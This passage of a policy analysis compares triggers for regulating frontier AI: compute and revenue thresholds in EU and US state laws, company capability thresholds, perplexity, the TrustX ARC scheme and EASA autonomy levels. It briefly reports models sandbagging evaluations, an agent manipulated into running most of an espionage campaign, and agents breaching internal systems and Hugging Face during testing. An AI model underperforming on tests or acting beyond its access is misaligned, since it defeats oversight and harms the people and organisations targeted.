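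The groups don't carry equal weight when a provider decides whether a risk is acceptable. For the main systemic risks, which include loss of control and cyberattacks, the provider must define tiers in terms of capabilities. It may add propensities or estimates of risk, but it can't define a tier by the level of oversight alone.

The deployment matters more in testing. Evaluators should give the model tools and surrounding software like those it will have in use.

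A provider must also update its safety report after release if it has reason to think a change has materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. The Code's examples include giving the model more tools and integrating it into AI systems in new ways. If a provider adds a scheduler that lets its coding agent work unattended, it may have to reassess the risks even though the model's weights haven't changed. If so, it would have to finish the reassessment before customers get the scheduler.

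### Compute and revenue in three US states

California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher than the EU's. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The EU's presumption would cover the model with 200 billion weights, but that model would fall well short of California's threshold.

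Developers of these models have more duties if they and their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those above the revenue threshold, called "large frontier developers", must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments, and regularly tell the state about risks from using their models internally.

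Revenue measures what a company can afford, not how capable its model is. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, though it acknowledged that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks too. A new company with wealthy investors and few customers could train a frontier model and still have only the lighter duties.

SB 53 includes autonomy in its definition of catastrophic risk. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model does certain things, such as carrying out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Unattended operation therefore affects which risks a developer has to consider, but not whether the law covers the developer.

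New York's RAISE Act now uses the same numbers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new state office will be able to make further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

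Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, also uses thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. It goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits start a year later.

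The state threshold may become outdated in the same way as the EU's. Only a handful of models currently exceed 10^26 operations, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. California at least requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

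Training compute does fairly well on those criteria, although outsiders often have to estimate it. But a threshold based on it can miss a capable model. A developer might train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, or have the model do more computation each time it answers, which the threshold doesn't count. Better algorithms can also keep a capable model below the threshold, even if nobody is trying to avoid the law.

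### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Companies try to measure the danger more directly. In a safety framework, a company describes a capability it would consider dangerous, tests its models for it, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model has it. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they set these capability thresholds. The EU's Code calls for measurable tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, so that the company plans safeguards before it needs them. Both leave most of the framework's content to the company.

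The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a threshold for AI that helps improve AI. A model reaches "High" if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", measured against what those researchers could do in 2024.

This threshold depends on what a model is able to do on its own, so a model that could do an engineer's work would meet it even if researchers approved every command. It is also hard to tell whether a model meets the threshold. OpenAI could count the research tasks its agents finish, as it did in October 2026, but would still have to judge how those tasks compare with having a good assistant for a year.

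A company could avoid reaching a threshold by testing its model half-heartedly. A model might also deliberately underperform in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code asks providers to guard against both, and to put at least as much effort into bringing out a model's abilities as likely misusers would.

The company can also change the threshold, and SB 53 does not forbid loosening it. The law requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days.

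### Perplexity as a possible trigger

A rule could also set a limit on a model's perplexity, although none of the laws above does so. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token in a passage, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

A model that gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the square root of 2 × 8. On average, its predictions are as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

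The measure is attractive because it gives a single number that improves fairly smoothly as models get better. Regulators could set a limit in advance without agreeing on a list of dangerous tasks.

Perplexity is a poor guide to what agents can do, though. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to fix bugs or recover from failed commands without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company close to its perplexity limit could therefore use reinforcement learning to build a much more capable agent with the same perplexity. Regulators would also need to specify the test passages and how to split them into tokens, since both affect the result.

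Perplexity also doesn't depend on an agent's permissions. A coding agent that waits for approval has the same score as one that works overnight without it, if both use the same model.

### A scheme that tiers deployments

The TrustX Agent Risk Classification framework (ARC), which Liu and colleagues published in July 2026, does depend on permissions. It is a voluntary method for organisations to assess agents they have built.

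The assessor records the type of agent and chooses one of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels, from L1, where the user directs everything, to L5, where the user only watches. The assessor then scores the agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions. Five of them show the range:

| Dimension | 1 (low) | 2 (medium) | 3 (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | A person can intervene | No real-time oversight |
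| Action authority | Reads or advises only | Creates or changes content | Can execute transactions in full |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Partly reversible | Irreversible or cascading |
| Data sensitivity | Public | Internal or confidential | Regulated or most valuable |

The other seven cover the scope of the agent's decisions, how errors compound over time, how many systems the agent reaches, how many people it could harm, its control over other agents, the risk from combining information, and the routes by which data can leave.

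An agent is high risk (Tier 3) if any dimension scores 3 or if it operates at L5. It is low risk (Tier 1) if every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5. All other agents are medium risk (Tier 2), and L3 or L4 autonomy can raise a borderline agent from low to medium. A team of agents gets the highest tier of any member.

Under Liu and colleagues' rules, the average never helps separate low risk from medium, though they say it does. An average of 1.5 requires at least one dimension to score 2, and a single 2 already makes the agent medium risk. In practice, the tier is the highest score, adjusted for the autonomy level.

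Requirements increase with the risk tier. Low-risk agents need documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. Medium-risk agents also get measures such as a kill switch, and high-risk agents may need outside validation and board approval.

The worked examples show that autonomy is only one way to reach the top tier. A decision-support tool that only advises people is high risk if it handles regulated medical data, even though its average is 1.42. By the same rule, the chatbot that summarised crash reports would be high risk if the reports contained regulated customer data, although EASA's definitions would put it at Level 1A.

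The tiers don't separate agents very well, though. Of the seven types of agent in the examples, four are high risk, three are medium and none is low. Even a tool that only suggests the next line of code is medium risk, because it has session memory and access to internal files. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues expect such a tool to be low risk.

The scores can also be questionable. The paper's example purchasing agent scores 1 for action authority, the score for a system that only reads or advises, although the paper describes such agents as executing payments. By the table's wording, an agent with full authority over payments should score 3, which would move the example from medium risk to high. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective, and this example suggests that subjectivity could change the risk level of the agents that need the most care.

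ARC's result also describes an agent only at the time of the assessment. An organisation should repeat the assessment whenever the agent's capabilities, tools or setting change, but this depends on someone noticing and reporting the change.

### Where each trigger attaches

| Trigger | Attaches to | When someone can measure it | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute: 10^25 operations in the EU, 10^26 in the three states | Model | Before training, from the developer's plans | Train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, or use more computation when the model runs |
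| Designation under Annex XIII | Model, including its tools and number of users | Mostly after testing or release | Add powerful tools only after the Commission's assessment |
| Revenue above $500 million | Developer and its affiliates | After each calendar year | Train the model at an unaffiliated company with little revenue |
| Company capability threshold | Model, tested with suitable tools | During and after training | Test weakly, or loosen the threshold |
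| Perplexity (hypothetical) | Model | During and after training | Improve skills that text prediction doesn't measure |
| TrustX ARC tier | Deployment | Once the tools and permissions are settled, and after each change | Score generously, or add tools without a new assessment |

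## Could EASA's levels decide how strictly frontier models are regulated?

In the simplest version of the proposal, a developer's duties depend only on the AI level of its system and rise with that level. A company offering a Level 1A system might only have to publish basic information about it. At Level 2A it would also have to test the system and keep logs, and at Level 3B it would need a regulator's approval before launch. Neither the computing power used to train the model nor the company's revenue would matter.

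EASA has not suggested that its levels should decide how strictly frontier models are regulated. When it presented its approach to Asia-Pacific authorities in September 2026, it said it did not mean that one regulatory model "should be copied unchanged". The levels are too narrow to settle the question alone, but they could help set the duties of whoever deploys a frontier model.

### The case for using the levels

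A system's EASA level is fairly easy to observe. An inspector can open a coding agent's settings, see whether it waits for approval, and give it a task to check that the setting works. Capability is harder to measure. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a useful threshold is a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what somebody can measure, and the level does well on measurability.

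It also reflects how much a person can still correct. The expected harm from mistakes on a single task is roughly

*p* × (1 − *c*) × *s*

where *p* is the chance that the system makes a harmful mistake, *c* is the chance that someone stops it in time, and *s* is how bad the harm would be. The AI level is a rough guide to how high *c* could be, since people can't catch more than their role allows.

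Evidence also seems to be weakest for the systems with the most authority. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on language-model agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. They found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data or diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or run the whole process themselves. A rule that required more proof at higher levels would push companies to produce the missing evidence.

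Finally, the rule would reward companies for keeping people in charge. A company would have fewer duties if its agent asked before deleting files, whereas under a compute threshold its duties would be the same either way. The reward could also tempt a company to name a supervisor who can't do the job, as the dispute over Tesla's cars suggests.

### A dangerous chatbot at the lowest level

Suppose someone who wants to make a biological weapon asks a chatbot to collect published research on a pathogen and explain the difficult steps. The chatbot only finds and explains information, while the user makes every decision and does all the laboratory work. The chatbot is at Level 1A, or 1B if it recommends a method, so its developer would have some of the lightest duties.

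EASA's levels are based on an end user who wants the flight to end safely. In this case, the only person who could stop the harm is the user, who wants it to happen, so the user's full authority offers no protection and *c* is close to zero.

Human direction did not make a real espionage campaign safe either. Liu and colleagues recount that a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code into spying on roughly 30 targets. The agent carried out about 80–90% of the attack by itself, and the attackers did the rest. A regulator looking only at the division of work would count the attackers' share as human involvement.

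Some prevention has to happen before a chatbot answers, because prosecution comes too late for a weapon that could kill thousands. A defender of the proposal could answer that the law should punish people who misuse a chatbot, not the developer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that enforcement after the fact should remain the main way to police illegal conduct involving AI, but it also points out that many rules about how AI is used are preventive in practice.

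How much prevention is worthwhile depends on how much the chatbot adds to what the user could already find and understand. That is a matter of the model's capability, which the AI level doesn't indicate.

OpenAI restricted cybersecurity use of its Astra model based on the model's capability, regardless of whether a user approved each command. The company said the model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would initially limit the strongest abilities in that area to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) criticizes developers' safety frameworks for barely addressing who downstream may obtain a dangerous capability. OpenAI's decision is at least one example of a developer restricting access, though the company made that decision itself.

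### Nearly every product at the top level

Under EASA's highest-capability rule, most general-purpose agents would be Level 3B, because some customer could run them unattended. A regulator would then have to impose either heavy duties on nearly everyone or light duties even on the riskiest users. Companies would also lose the reward for keeping people in charge, since one whose product already had an unattended mode could add five more without changing its level.

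The regulator could avoid this by classifying each deployment instead of the product. The level would then depend on which modes the customer's administrator had unlocked. A law firm that used the product only for advice might be at Level 1B, while a software company that ran it overnight would be at Level 3.

This restores the distinction but creates far more work. If a product had 200,000 business customers and 2% of them unlocked the scheduler, that product alone would have 4,000 Level 3 deployments. No regulator could examine each one as EASA examines an aircraft system. Customers would have to classify their own deployments, and the regulator would need something besides the level to decide which to check.

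### Models that stay inside the company

Nobody can assign an AI level to a model at the start of training, because it has no end user yet. After training, the developer may use the model for months before releasing it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release.

Some models are never released. Anthropic's "Model 2" appears to be more powerful than Mythos 5, and Axios reports that the company uses it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data but has no plans to release it. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions it trains but does not intend to release.

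Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources, though Anthropic's account of Model 2 supports part of the story.

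If duties began only at release, a company could avoid them by keeping its strongest model for internal use, even though internal use can be riskier than a public product. Kwon and Casper explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that companies often give internal systems fewer safeguards and more access. Employees may use "helpful-only" versions, which developers design to comply with any request. An internal agent may also be able to start training runs or change experimental code.

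Harm can also occur before release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents breached the company's internal systems during testing and also broke into Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

Supporters of the levels can give a good partial reply by treating internal use as a deployment. An employee who directs an agent is an end user in EASA's sense. An agent that starts training runs overnight with nobody involved is Level 3B, whether or not customers see the model.

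Lawmakers have begun to regulate internal use. As recently as April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* said that governance of such use "appears absent". The table is based on Kwon and Casper's comparison from January 2026.

| Law or proposal | How it covers internal use | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably covers systems that a provider puts into service for its own use | Providers judge which changes are material, and detailed model reports are due only when a model goes on the market |
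| California's SB 53 | Large developers assess the risks and send the state confidential summaries every quarter | The law doesn't define "extensive" internal use or require developers to register |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's, with registration | The same term is undefined, and the register doesn't list internal systems |
| Federal AI Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Developers must hand over code, data and weights on request | The ban on non-compliant deployment applies only once a system leaves the developer |

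The European entry is the least certain. Kwon and Casper rely partly on a recital under which a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The Act exempts systems made solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that using AI to speed up commercial model development should not qualify for that exemption. Pistillo, however, calls the Act's coverage of internal deployment "an open question".

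Even a law that clearly covered internal use would leave a gap before anyone used the model. For example, a thief could copy the weights during training. A compute threshold can already apply by then, but *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing compute thresholds attach no duties to inference, the running of a trained model. They don't respond to how people use the model. The levels respond to use but don't apply before it, which is a reason to use both.

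### Licensed pilots and declared purposes

EASA's scheme also depends on conditions that aviation already meets. A system has a declared purpose, trained people operate it, and an authority can refuse to approve it. In Issue 02, EASA expects organisations that operate AI systems to make sure their end users' licences and certificates take account of AI, whereas anyone with a credit card can direct a coding agent.

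EASA suggests that authorities ask an applicant several questions, including what the system should not be used for. The developer of a runway camera could answer in a paragraph, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot could keep adding to the list indefinitely. The EU and the three American states with frontier laws also let developers release models without prior approval, so a developer may never need an authority to accept its answer.

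This objection is weaker for organisations that create such conditions themselves. A hospital can decide what a system is for, train its staff and answer to a health regulator. Zheng and colleagues report that ExxonMobil has run a review process with risk questionnaires and trained advisers for two years, although the company had to update it for agents. The levels could fit deployments like these reasonably well, but they fit a public chatbot much less well because nobody has trained its users or agreed with them on a purpose.

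### Three ways to set the duties

Adding severity, as EASA does, would deal with much of the trouble, because a dangerous Level 1A system could then face strict duties.

EASA bases severity on the effects of a failure, and a chatbot that correctly explains how to grow a pathogen has not failed. A regulator could widen severity to include misuse. But estimating the severity of misuse would require testing what the model can do, and the result would be much the same for every deployment that gave the public full access. It would make more sense to test the model once and place the resulting duties on the company that trained it.

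The model developer's duties would therefore depend on the model's capability, while those of the deployer, the organisation that uses the model, would depend on the AI level and severity of the deployment. A company that uses its own model would have both sets of duties.

| Design | Chatbot that could help build a weapon | Model used only inside the company | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level alone | Light duties | Covered only if internal use counts as deployment | Ignores how bad the harm could be |
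| Level and severity | Strict duties only if severity includes misuse | Covered only if internal use counts as deployment | Needs a safety assessment for each deployment |
| Split between model and deployment | Strict duties for the model developer | Covered from training onwards | Two sets of rules, and possible disputes over who is responsible |

Under the split, compute would be an early filter. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls such thresholds an imprecise way of identifying potentially dangerous models for closer attention, including capability tests. The imprecision matters less if the results of those tests then determine which duties apply.

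The law could still miss a small but capable model, so it would need a second criterion. It could use the definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which counts a model as frontier AI if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. A model that met either criterion would need testing. Depending on the results, its developer might have to protect the weights, restrict who can use certain abilities, and control how it uses the model internally.

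For the deployment, Bilal and colleagues offer a useful format called an assurance contract. They describe each step *k* on a ladder of autonomy as

*A*ₖ = (*T*ₖ read, *T*ₖ write, *G*ₖ)

*T*ₖ read is the set of tools the agent can use to look things up, *T*ₖ write is the set it can use to change things, and *G*ₖ is the set of gates it cannot bypass, such as human approval or an automatic policy check. The contract also sets the evidence required at that step, a limit on the agent's activity, a plan for undoing its changes, and audit requirements.

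For the agent fixing the login page, the reading tools would search files and crash reports, and the writing tools would edit code. A gate might block any release until the tests pass. Bilal and colleagues present the contract as their own synthesis, so it is a plausible template but has no record of preventing accidents.

### One model in three deployments

The matrix below illustrates how deployment duties could depend on both level and severity. No regulator uses it, and EASA instead marks each of its objectives separately. "Minor" means the harm is reversible and stays within one organisation. "Serious" means a person could suffer injury or a large loss, and "catastrophic" means many people could die. Each cell adds to the duties in the cells above it and to its left.

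| | Minor | Serious | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Keep logs and name a responsible person | Test the advice before use | Get an outside review before use |
| Level 2 | Test the means of stopping and undoing actions | Plant errors and measure how many get through | Enforce safety limits outside the model |
| Level 3 | Enforce permissions outside the model | Run an independent monitor | Not allowed for now |

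Suppose three organisations rent the same frontier model. Its developer trained it with 3 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds the thresholds in both the EU and the American states, and found in testing that it has dangerous knowledge of biology.

A health company uses the model in a public chatbot that gives advice on common symptoms. The chatbot is Level 1B because users decide whether to follow the advice. The potential harm is serious because bad advice could lead someone to put off urgent treatment.

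A retailer has an agent that updates the staff handbook every night and publishes the changes with nobody involved, which makes it Level 3B. The agent can reach only the handbook, and staff can restore any earlier version, so the severity is minor.

A water company could use an agent to work out changes to the chemicals in a town's supply and carry out each change once an operator approves it. The agent would be Level 2A, at least under EASA's rule for doubtful cases. But a wrong dose could be catastrophic, and restoring the old dose would not help people who had already drunk the water. Zheng and colleagues similarly contrast an agent that saves code to a version-control system, where people can reverse the change, with one that sends commands to an industrial chemical process.

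| Deployment | Level alone | Compute threshold | Split design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health chatbot (1B, serious) | Lightest duties of the three | Duties for the model developer only | Model duties, plus logs and tested advice |
| Handbook agent (3B, minor) | Heaviest duties of the three | The same | Model duties, plus logs, a tested way to undo changes, and enforced permissions |
| Water agent (2A, catastrophic) | Duties between the other two | The same | Model duties, plus outside review, planted errors and enforced safety limits, among others |

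The handbook agent needs the most scrutiny if judged by level alone, although staff could undo even its worst night of work in minutes. The split instead gives the water agent the heaviest deployment duties.

A compute threshold doesn't distinguish between the three deployments and puts no duty on the water company. If that company switched to a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, the compute-based duties would normally disappear, because the new model would fall below even the EU's threshold. The water would be just as easy to poison, so under the split the company's duties would stay the same.

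The chatbot shows why the model duties are worth having. Its deployment duties cover bad health advice but not a user who wants a weapon. Under the split, the model's developer would have to deal with that risk before the health company could rent the model. A rule that combined level with severity of failure would produce the same deployment duties for all three organisations but would not address the weapon risk.

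The last cell would probably be the most disputed. Suppose a frontier developer lets an agent start large training runs overnight without supervision. If the regulator decided that the worst result could be catastrophic, the developer would have to bring back a supervisor or reduce the agent's permissions. The developer could object that the harm from an unsupervised training run is speculative, unlike the well-understood harm from a poisoned water supply. The regulator would have no accident record to settle the argument, and waiting for one would mean allowing the accidents that regulation is meant to prevent.

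### Who would classify and who would check

The model developer would report its training compute and capability tests. The deployer would classify the deployment, because it knows what the agent is allowed to do and who monitors it. If the level were in doubt, the deployer would have to choose the higher one, as EASA's applicants do. It would also have less to gain from choosing too low a level than under a rule based on level alone. For example, the water company would still need an outside review if it called its agent Level 1B.

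An AI regulator could check the model, with help from independent auditors. The industry's existing regulator would usually be a better choice for serious and catastrophic deployments, since a water inspector knows more about chemical doses than an AI office does. A third party could also certify the highest level at which an agent may run, much as Feng and colleagues propose. Minor deployments would get only occasional spot checks, which seems tolerable when someone can undo the damage.

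Internal systems are the hardest to check. A released product attracts attention from users, researchers and journalists, but Kwon and Casper point out that a regulator can't request documents about a system it doesn't know exists. A register of developers' internal Level 3 systems would help. Kwon and Casper also note that American nuclear regulators have inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data. A frontier developer might object that every inspector with access to its systems increases the risk of theft, and the regulator would have to take that seriously.

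### When to classify again

At least three kinds of change should trigger a new look: a new tool, a wider permission and a new model version.

If the retailer gives its handbook agent an email tool, the agent stays at Level 3B, but it could now send confidential staff records to every customer, and nobody could get them back. The severity of a potential failure rises from minor to serious, so the retailer needs an independent monitor.

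If the water company lets its agent change doses overnight and alert an operator only when something looks wrong, the level rises from 2A to 3A. Under the matrix, the company could not do this.

A new model version may not change the level or severity, but the old test results would no longer be good evidence, because two models with the same permissions can behave very differently. The model's developer would repeat its capability tests, and each deployer would retest its own system.

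Aviation has a process for classifying design changes, and EASA expects that changes to AI may need new criteria. Deciding which changes are big enough to matter is the hard part, and the EU's Code leaves much of that judgment to the provider. Kwon and Casper describe a system that passes an assessment in January, then is fine-tuned daily and given new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, even though the company could call each step immaterial.

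One remedy is to compare the system with the last assessed version instead of the previous day's version. Suppose a company must reassess an agent whenever the agent's success rate on a set of risky tasks rises by five percentage points. Twenty updates that each add one point would never trigger a reassessment if the company compared each update only with the one before, but the fifth would trigger one if the company compared it with the last assessed version.

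Evidence from daily use can also trigger a new review. EASA asks developers to decide in advance which data to record in service, and to set target values for checking whether their design assumptions still hold. The water company might have assumed that its operators would catch 95% of planted errors. If they catch only 70% after a year of approving sensible doses, the deployment needs a new review, even though the agent's tools, permissions and model have not changed.
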